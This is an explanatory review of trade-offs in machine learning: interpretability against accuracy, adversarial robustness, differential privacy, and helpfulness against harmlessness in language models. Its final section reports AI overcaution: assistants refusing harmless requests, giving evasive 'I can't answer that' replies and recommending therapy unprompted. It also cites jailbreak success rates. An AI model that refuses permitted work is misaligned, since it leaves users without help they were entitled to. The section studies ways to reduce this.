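Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already easy to understand, such as age or income. She argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared.

Her main example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS found it in the Broward County records that the previous section described. The whole model is:

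1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin reports that the two models have similar error rates on these data. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries on the COMPAS questionnaire, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A model with many inputs can therefore be less accurate in a courthouse than in a test on clean data.

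The COMPAS comparison doesn't test a complex machine-learning model against a simple one, so it is weaker evidence about complexity than it first appears. Experts designed COMPAS without using a standard machine-learning algorithm. Rudin notes that it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that the secrecy doesn't give defendants more accurate predictions. For evidence about complexity, Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

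Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy over the course of a project. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had recorded it, and correcting these improved performance significantly. The team's most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful inputs.

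### Searching for a simple model

If good simple models exist, it may seem odd that developers so often fail to find them. One reason is that the search is hard. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

Here λ is the amount of training error the developer will accept to make the list one rule shorter. Suppose a list of five rules misclassifies 34% of cases and a list of 20 rules misclassifies 30%. If λ is 1 percentage point, the 15 extra rules would have to reduce the error by at least 15 points to be worth including. They reduce it by only four, so the algorithm selects the shorter list. If λ is 0.2 points, they need to reduce it by only three points, so the algorithm selects the longer list.

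Checking every possible list would take far too long, so older algorithms added one condition at a time and never reconsidered the whole list. Rudin says such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most lists without checking them, and it found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Where an older algorithm produced a long or inaccurate list, part of the apparent trade-off came from the search method.

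Rudin suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Comparisons across many datasets

Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens drew on a much broader test, carried out with Sofie Goethals. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) reports that on nearly 100 datasets, a more explainable model could be used 70% of the time without sacrificing accuracy. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* gives the share as almost 70%.

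The study's own results are less favourable to simple models. It covered 90 datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. The interpretable models were decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions (weighted sums of the inputs), with at most seven elements each. The opaque models were random forests (which combine many decision trees), support vector machines, small neural networks, and trees, rule sets and regressions with more than 50 elements. For each dataset, the researchers compared the best interpretable model with the best opaque one by F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

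In the study, the best opaque model beat the best interpretable one on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%), and an interpretable model did at least as well on the other 28 (31%). The INSEAD articles give almost the same percentage as the opaque model's 69%, but describe it as the share of datasets on which using an interpretable model sacrificed no accuracy. INSEAD Knowledge doesn't say how small a loss it counts as no sacrifice. Its figure may allow for small losses, or somebody may have misreported the share of datasets on which the opaque model won as the share on which it didn't.

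The size of the losses supports a more careful version of the INSEAD claim. The loss was small for most datasets but very large for a few. It tended to be larger when a straight line separated the two outcomes poorly, and smaller when the data contained a lot of noise or irrelevant information. Noise lowered the scores of both kinds of model, but it lowered those of the opaque models more, perhaps because they learned some of the noise as if it were a real pattern. A hospital or a lender therefore can't infer much about its own data from an average over 90 datasets, and has to run the comparison itself.

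Changing the training method also recovered some of the lost accuracy. The researchers trained small interpretable models to imitate the best opaque model's predictions instead of learning from the original labels. On the datasets where the opaque model had been more accurate, these imitators were on average more accurate than interpretable models trained in the usual way, possibly because the opaque model had filtered out some noise. The comparison slightly favours the imitators because they included two additional types of model, but it still suggests that some of the original gap depended on the training method.

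The limit of seven elements matters too, because it excludes some newer methods that many researchers call interpretable. One is the explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. A user can see from the curve for income, for example, how each level of income changes the prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets from the same public collection that the earlier study used. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers. No method was reliably best at predicting categories, and the characteristics of a dataset did not show which method would do best on it.

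Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with one another, so their results do not measure the gap to black boxes. The results do suggest that a developer who finds one interpretable method inaccurate on a classification task has learned little about how accurate the others would be. For a comparison with opaque models, they cite work by Kruschel and colleagues on models built from separate curves, and call it strong evidence against the trade-off. The "interpretability tax" that Billa and colleagues found was in training time, because methods that search for very compact models take significantly longer to run.

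These results also depend on how interpretability is defined. An explainable boosting machine with 100 inputs has at least 100 curves. A person can inspect any one of them but can't hold the whole model in mind, though they could do so with the three rules for predicting arrest. Billa and colleagues judged interpretability by a model's structure and did not test whether people understood the models.

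### Images, speech and language

A pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels cannot recognise a face. For decades, researchers designed more meaningful inputs by hand, such as the edges in a picture, and gave them to simpler models. Crook and colleagues point out that this never worked well enough for recognising images or processing language. Deep learning succeeded by having the network learn its own features, which are spread across many parts of the network and combine in complicated ways. Rudin suggests that if a black box can find a useful pattern, an interpretable model might find it too. Crook and colleagues consider this unlikely for images and language, given how long researchers tried to build such models.

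The evidence for a gap is much stronger here than for tables, but it consists of failed attempts to close it. Crook and colleagues define the trade-off as a claim that, for some real tasks, better performance "necessarily" reduces explainability. The evidence they cite makes that claim plausible but doesn't prove it. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but says that developers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. For example, the network can compare a new image with earlier examples, so that a person can follow part of its reasoning, though not every calculation.

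A model that looks interpretable may also depend on one that isn't. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, trained models to sort 42,000 Chinese medical devices into three risk classes from their written descriptions. Neural networks were the most accurate. Logistic regression was only slightly less accurate, and Han and colleagues describe it as clearly interpretable. But its inputs were 768 numbers with no plain meaning, which a language model called BERT had produced from each description. A regulator could read the weight on each number but could not tell from it whether a word such as "implantable" had affected the classification.

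Another strategy is to keep the large network and study how it works internally. Crook and colleagues describe a method that generates the image that a given part of the network responds to most strongly, which indicates what that part detects. Another method measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects a classification. Because these methods study a finished network, they need not reduce its accuracy. If they eventually explained a large model completely and faithfully, the trade-off would disappear without anyone having to build a small model that performs as well.

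### Accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding in finance

Organisations that use AI have more to weigh than accuracy and interpretability. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance. They asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance with rules, cost and speed, and to explain the order. They conclude that accuracy, ease of understanding and compliance form a "trilemma". Interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system, while ease of understanding decided whether colleagues would use it.

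Compliance requirements can rule out opaque models before anyone compares accuracy. Two interviewees said that European banking authorities do not allow black boxes in decision-making. Another described a bank in Asia that used opaque models with unusual inputs, such as how often customers logged in to its app, and expanded its credit card base by 40%. These inputs may have helped more than the type of model, and an interpretable model could have used them too, so the example doesn't show that the bank needed an opaque model.

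The interviews also show that an added explanation can fail even when it is technically sound. The interviewee who described the Asian bank had shown business colleagues charts made with SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. The colleagues were used to regression coefficients and could not understand the charts, so the data scientists had to translate them by hand. Some firms now use language models to write such explanations in plain words, but one interviewee warned that this text may have little to do with what the predictive model used.

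The sample was small and mostly European, and Evite and colleagues used the rankings as prompts for discussion, not as data for statistical analysis. Their "trilemma" describes what professionals care about and does not show that a bank can't have all three properties at once. A credit model with a few clear rules might be accurate, lawful and easy to understand. The interviews did not test whether such a model would be accurate enough, which depends on the bank's data.

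## Do robustness and privacy cost accuracy?

Making a model robust or private currently usually makes it less accurate, but for different reasons. Nobody has proved that a classifier of real images must lose accuracy to resist deliberate tampering, but the most robust classifiers are still 4 to 21 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary ones, depending on the test. For privacy, theorems prove that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The loss shrinks as the dataset grows, and on one well-known test developers reduced it to less than two points.

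### A task in which accuracy requires fragility

Robustness here means giving the right answer after an attacker makes small changes to the input. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is the share of images a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack.

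The most successful defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer searches for the permitted changes to the training images that most mislead the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the altered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this can improve accuracy on unaltered images when training images are scarce, but lowers it on full datasets. They also constructed a task in which no method can make a model robust without losing accuracy, which shows that the loss need not be caused by adversarial training itself.

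The classifier in this task must tell two classes apart, plus and minus. One strong input equals +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. The other inputs are weak. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 for plus or −0.03 for minus. Any one of them is almost useless, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero more than 99% of the time.

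An attacker who can shift every input by 0.06 can move the averages of the weak inputs from +0.03 to −0.03, so they look like inputs from the other class. A classifier that uses only the weak inputs is then right less than 1% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong input.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

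$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where p is the reliability of the strong input, here 0.95. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%. To see why, consider the 5% of unaltered cases in which the strong input is wrong. A classifier that is 99% accurate can fail on at most a fifth of them, so in the other four-fifths it must follow the weak inputs against the strong one. The attack makes the remaining 95% of cases look just the same, except that now the strong input is right. The classifier still follows the weak inputs at least four times in five, so it gets at most a fifth of that 95% right. A classifier that uses only the strong input scores 95% on both measures.

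The trade-off is fundamental for this task. More data would not remove it, because the theorem covers even a classifier that knows all the probabilities exactly. The trade-off does depend on the strong input being imperfect, on the attacker being able to reverse all the weak inputs at once, and on there being no other clue to the class. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that real images may be similar. In their small experiment on handwritten digits, a simple classifier became more accurate but less robust as they gave it more weakly informative pixels.

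### Are real images like this?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that robustness and accuracy are not at odds. They first measured how close images of different classes come to each other in four datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
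|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

These figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance between images from different classes is more than twice the attack size, so an attacker cannot move an image even halfway to one from another class.

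Yang and colleagues then proved that such separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose possible images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the class containing the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier never makes a mistake, with or without such an attack. The proof does not apply to the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, where the classes overlap because a weak input can take any value in either class.

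The theorem concerns every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the datasets are representative. Their argument depends heavily on this assumption, because a finite sample from Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test. Two random lists of 10,000 weak inputs almost always differ by more than 3 at some position, far more than twice the attack size of 0.06. The measured distances therefore can't rule out a trade-off like the one in the constructed task. Human vision is better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible, though Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use faint patterns that people ignore.

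The proof also doesn't show how to train such a classifier, which would need access to every possible image in each class. A developer can compare a new image only with those in the training set. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that classifiers based on this comparison reach a clean accuracy of only about 35% on CIFAR-10.

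Yang and colleagues attributed the trade-off to training methods, and their experiments partly support this. An ordinary network classified 93.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but none under attack. Adversarial training produced a network that scored 83.5% on clean test images and 43.5% under attack. On its training images, the same network scored 99.8% and 93.5%. It was therefore both accurate and robust on the images it had trained on, but this combination did not generalize to new ones.

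They therefore added dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to help it cope with new data. On the house numbers, dropout raised one robust network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so at least some of the apparent trade-off depended on the training method. An ordinary network with dropout still had a higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%.

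### The gap since 2020

Researchers have since raised both scores without closing the gap. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same strong attacks. The table shows the most robust model on each dataset. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The attacks on ImageNet are half the size of those on the other datasets.

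| Dataset | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Part of the gap exists because the best ordinary models have different designs from the robust ones. Where Bunzel could compare a robust model with an ordinary one of identical design, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The gap on ImageNet has narrowed. Robust models published in 2019 averaged 25 points lower in clean accuracy than the best ordinary model of the time, and by 2024, the year of the newest model on the leaderboard, the difference was less than 14 points.

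Robust accuracy is still far from 100%, partly because of how it is tested. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with more computing power, larger models and better artificial training images. Its best network reached 73.7%, and its fitted curves level off below 100%. People also failed to recognise many of the altered images that this network got wrong. A permitted change can evidently make a picture unrecognisable without bringing it close to any picture of another class, so the distances that Yang and colleagues measured could not reveal this problem.

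Bai and colleagues instead combined an ordinary network with a robust one by averaging their output probabilities. This works because the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A third network checks for signs of an attack and adjusts the other two networks' weights in the average. On CIFAR-100, the combination reached 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% robust accuracy. Compared with the most robust CIFAR-100 model in the table, it gains ten points of clean accuracy and loses six points of robust accuracy, so neither model is better on both measures. Bai and colleagues describe the gap between earlier methods and what is possible under Yang and colleagues' theorem as "still huge".

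*Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a training method with a higher average of clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than nine earlier methods. But a developer who needs a robust image classifier today still has to accept lower accuracy, whether or not a better classifier is possible in principle. Stronger attacks have defeated many earlier defences and could also lower the robust accuracy reported so far.

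### What differential privacy guarantees

For privacy, the existence of a trade-off is settled and the open question is its size. Attackers have recovered passages of text and recognisable images from trained models. Differential privacy limits such leaks. Formally, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models. In words, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Developers normally set δ below one divided by the number of records.

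Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger privacy. The factor e^ε is 2.7 when ε is 1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and almost 3,000 when ε is 8. Many published results use an ε of 8, a far weaker guarantee than an ε of 1, so an accuracy figure for a private model means little without its ε.

### Clipped gradients and added noise

A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the developer takes a batch of records and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient shows how to change the network's parameters to reduce its error on that record. In ordinary training, the developer then changes the parameters according to the average gradient.

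The standard private method, DP-SGD, adds two operations. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, write the update as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \text{clip}_C(g_i) + \frac{\sigma C}{B}\,\xi\right]$$

Here w stands for the parameters, η for the step size, B for the number of records in the batch and g for each record's gradient. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, which limits each record's effect. The last term adds enough random noise to hide whether any particular record was in the batch; ξ is a draw from a normal distribution and σ sets the noise level. Every step uses some of the privacy budget, so a fixed ε also limits how long training can continue.

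Clipping distorts the average gradient and noise obscures it, so both slow down learning. Larger batches reduce the noise because the formula divides it by the batch size B. At the same σ, a batch of 100,000 records has a hundredth of the noise of a batch of 1,000. But larger batches also take more computation, and they use up the privacy budget faster unless the developer raises σ.

### What the lower bounds prove

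Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved a minimum cost that applies to every private algorithm. They studied convex problems, in which the error has no misleading low points where training could get stuck. Some common simple models, such as linear classifiers, lead to problems of this kind. For a model with p parameters and a dataset of n records, the average loss per record must in the worst case exceed the lowest possible loss by roughly

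$$\frac{\sqrt{p}}{\varepsilon n}$$

The formula leaves out a constant factor and assumes the loss is scaled to vary by at most 1 for each record. With 100 parameters and an ε of 1, it gives 0.01 for 1,000 records and 0.001 for 10,000. Bassily and colleagues found algorithms that come close to this minimum, so better algorithms could not reduce the worst-case increase in loss much further.

The trade-off is therefore fundamental for a hospital with a fixed set of patient records and a required ε, but an organisation that can collect more records can make the loss of accuracy as small as it likes. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) states a similar limit as the number of people whose data an analyst needs to answer a set of statistical questions both privately and accurately. That number grows in proportion to 1/ε, so halving ε roughly doubles it.

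Neither result directly gives the loss of accuracy for a neural network, whose training problem is not convex, or for data that are easier than the worst case. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why private models may still do worse on realistic data. A dataset of bird photographs, for instance, may include many rare views, such as an unusual species half hidden by leaves, with only one example of each. To recognise another picture of a rare view, a model may have to memorise the label of that one example, which a small ε prevents.

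Feldman calculated the loss of accuracy for a simplified case with 50,000 kinds of example, a few common and most rare, and a dataset of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. If a model with ten possible answers cannot memorise these examples, its error rate is about seven percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%. Most of this extra error falls on uncommon cases. The theory therefore also explains why privacy can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, so the loss of accuracy is also a fairness problem.

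### How accuracy rose

The history of CIFAR-10 shows how much of the early cost came from the methods. All the results in this table use differential privacy.

| Result | ε | Public images used first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier network that Tramèr and Boneh cite | 7.53 | None | 66.2% |
| Tramèr and Boneh, 2020 | 3 | None | 69.3% |
| Best earlier result that De and colleagues cite | 7.5 | None | 71.7% |
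| De and colleagues, 2022 | 8 | None | 81.4% |
| Tramèr and Boneh, 2020 | 2 | ImageNet | 92.7% |
| De and colleagues, 2022 | 1 | ImageNet | 94.7% |
| De and colleagues, 2022 | 8 | ImageNet | 96.7% |

In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) trained a network on hand-designed features, such as the outputs of filters that respond to edges, instead of raw pixels. The network then had less to learn and made faster progress within the same privacy budget. A network that learned from raw pixels needed about ten times as much private data to outperform it.

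De and colleagues raised accuracy by almost ten points at nearly the same ε while still using DP-SGD and a standard large network. They used larger batches, tuned the settings carefully, and averaged the network's parameters over the course of training. They also averaged each image's gradient over several altered copies before clipping, so that the copies together counted as one record. The accuracy gain contradicted several researchers' argument that large networks must do badly under DP-SGD because the total noise grows with the number of parameters.

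The true ε in these studies is somewhat higher than reported, because both teams tried many settings on the same private data and did not count the resulting privacy loss.

The largest gains came from public pretraining, in which the developer trains a network on images that need no protection before using DP-SGD on the private ones. On ImageNet, De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy at an ε of 8 without other data. With pretraining on JFT-4B, a vast collection of other images, they reached 86.7%, compared with 88.5% for the same pretrained network without privacy. Privacy therefore lowered accuracy by 1.8 points at an ε of 8, and by 4.7 points at the much stricter ε of 0.5. The privacy guarantee does not cover people whose pictures were in the pretraining data.

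### Medical images

Pretraining works best when the public images resemble the private ones, but the private images that most need protection often look very different from public ones. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) tested established methods on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The techniques that De and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10 gave inconsistent results. For example, training on altered copies of each image usually helped with the X-rays but not with the retinal photographs. One model pretrained on billions of internet images classified CIFAR-10 very well without further training, but did no better than chance on the retinal photographs.

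The best private model for the retinal images was a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its AUC was 69.3% at an ε of 1, 79.2% at 3 and 80.8% at 8, compared with 83.6% for the same network without privacy. The loss shrank from about 14 points to 3 as the privacy guarantee weakened. The best published result without privacy was 95.1%. The same network was 11.5 points below that even without noise, so noise cannot explain most of the gap between the best result and the private model at an ε of 8.

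### A language model trained privately from the start

Most of a language model's training data is used in pretraining, so adding privacy only during fine-tuning leaves that data unprotected. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, therefore used DP-SGD throughout the training of a one-billion-parameter Google model, with an ε of 2 and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. They tested about a million training passages and found none that the model had memorised, while every earlier Gemma model trained without privacy had memorised some.

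They compared the model with a newer Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma (private) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much private training reduces performance, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older data and training recipe. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), so information about a person that appears in many sequences gets less protection.

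Benchmarks can also fail to measure some of the accuracy lost to privacy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an older language model further on Wikipedia articles that were new to it, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, the original article supported 37.7% of the model's claims when it was trained without differential privacy, 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8. The decline was smaller for science articles, from 56.1% to 53.5%. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise added for privacy spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

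On many science topics, the private model made more false claims than the ordinary one even though it predicted the text better, so the usual measure of a language model's quality, how well it predicts text, did not reveal the problem. Ramesh and colleagues also varied how often each fact appeared in the training data. A private model learned a fact only after it had appeared several times, and under the strictest privacy settings it did not learn the facts even at the highest frequencies they tried.

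## Must a language model give up helpfulness to be harmless, or answers to be truthful?

A language model has to make these trade-offs only to some extent. Since 2022, developers have found ways to make language models both more helpful and less harmful, so training methods caused much of the early conflict between these goals. But safety training still often makes models refuse harmless requests, and it can lower their scores on reasoning tests. For truthfulness, researchers have proved that certain kinds of model must make false statements, but these proofs don't cover a model that can say "I don't know". Such a model can avoid false answers, but it will also decline some questions it would have guessed right.

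### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then usually turn it into an assistant with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose stages Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set out. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

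$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a one-point lead means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on examples. Without that penalty, the scores can rise while the answers get worse.

The conflict starts when people compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose a user asks for a stranger's home address. People choosing the more helpful answer pick the one that gives the address, and people choosing the less harmful answer pick the refusal. A single reward model trained on both sets of choices has to score refusals high for this request and low for a request for a museum's address. If it can't tell the two requests apart, one set of choices raises its score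 for refusals and the other lowers it.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict in terms of the gradients that guide training. Each set of choices has its own gradient. Developers often add the gradients together with fixed weights, but when they point in opposing directions, the sum can improve one quality and worsen the other, even if another direction would have improved both. Chen and colleagues' method looks for such a direction at each step. They report that, on three families of models, it achieved better combinations of safety and helpfulness than earlier methods of this type. The method stops helping when no small change would improve both qualities, but a larger model, or one with different training data, may get past that point.

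### The conflict in early assistants

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In one task, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with ordinary jobs and picked the more helpful of two answers. In another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained on only one set of choices did much worse than chance on the other, so what it had learned was systematically wrong for the other task.

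Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons did well on both, and larger models handled the mixture better. When Bai and colleagues increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

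Part of the conflict came from how the team collected its data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answer in each pair, so the assistant learned what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. A reply like "I can't answer that" was enough for a very good harmlessness score and was easier to learn than being helpful. Some early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness requests in training, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply rather than the more harmful one.

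### The alignment tax

A related worry is that training a model to behave well makes it less capable in general. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) warns that developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax, and may leave powerful systems unaligned instead. The researchers found that their training lowered performance on some tasks, but they undid most of the loss.

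The alignment tax, meaning the performance a model loses through alignment, depended on the model's size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports that adding a prompt that told models to be helpful, honest and harmless made small models significantly worse at writing computer code but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better. Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern after RLHF. Their small models got worse on a wide range of tests, while the two largest improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and did as well as before when it contained some. The comparison may favour the large models somewhat, because the team had collected its human feedback using the largest one. Even so, anyone who tested only small models in 2022 would have found a loss that did not occur in the large ones.

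### Constitutional AI

Later in 2022, Anthropic replaced the human judgements of harmlessness with a model's own, guided by a short list of written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests that are meant to provoke harmful behaviour. It then criticises its answer in light of one of the principles and rewrites it, often several times. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
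2. The new model produces pairs of answers, and a model judges which one fits the principles better. These judgements, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, train a reward model for the usual reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers then compared the resulting assistants in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, the new assistants were less harmful than those trained on human feedback alone, so the observed frontier moved outwards. This was partly because the earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, whereas the new method trained the assistant to explain its objections.

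The test also used a different standard: crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so an assistant that dodged questions lost points it might previously have kept. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better definition of harmlessness. In a memo on the method, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the trade-off can be real "when using RLHF", which ties it to a training method rather than a general law.

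### Reasoning about safety before answering

A model can give fewer harmful answers simply by refusing more requests, so a fair test has to measure both harmful answers and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. Because these questions are chosen to trigger mistaken refusals, over-refusal rates on such tests can be far higher than in everyday use.

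Having the model think about safety before it answers can reduce both kinds of mistake. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to do this with a method called deliberative alignment. OpenAI first gives a model a request along with the written safety policy, and records its reasoning and answer. It then trains the model on the request, reasoning and answer without the policy, so that the model learns to recall and apply the policy by itself.

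In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler version without a written policy. Their training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, penalises it for refusing harmless ones, and adds a bonus for harmless answers that are better than its average attempt. The table shows three small models before and after this training. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

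| Model | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless questions refused | Change in maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.6% → 6.4% | 11.1% → 8.7% | +4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.0% → 2.4% | 11.1% → 8.7% | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.1% → 0.3% | 3.7% → 6.9% | +2.9 points |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as breaking the trade-off between safety and usefulness. That description fits the first model, which improved in all three columns, but the second became much worse at maths and the third almost doubled its needless refusals. Whether the method avoids a trade-off can therefore depend on the model.

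### Partial answers in place of refusals

Some requests are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered one version in full and refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious wording. It had learned to judge requests by the user's apparent intent, but users can easily disguise their intent.

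For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to judge its own answer instead. In this method, called safe completion, the model can answer in full, give general guidance without dangerous detail, or refuse and suggest something else. The reward is

$$\text{reward} = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a question about explosives scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 gets 0.1, and a summary of the safety rules that scores 0.5 and 1 gets 0.5. The model therefore learns to offer as much help as the policy allows.

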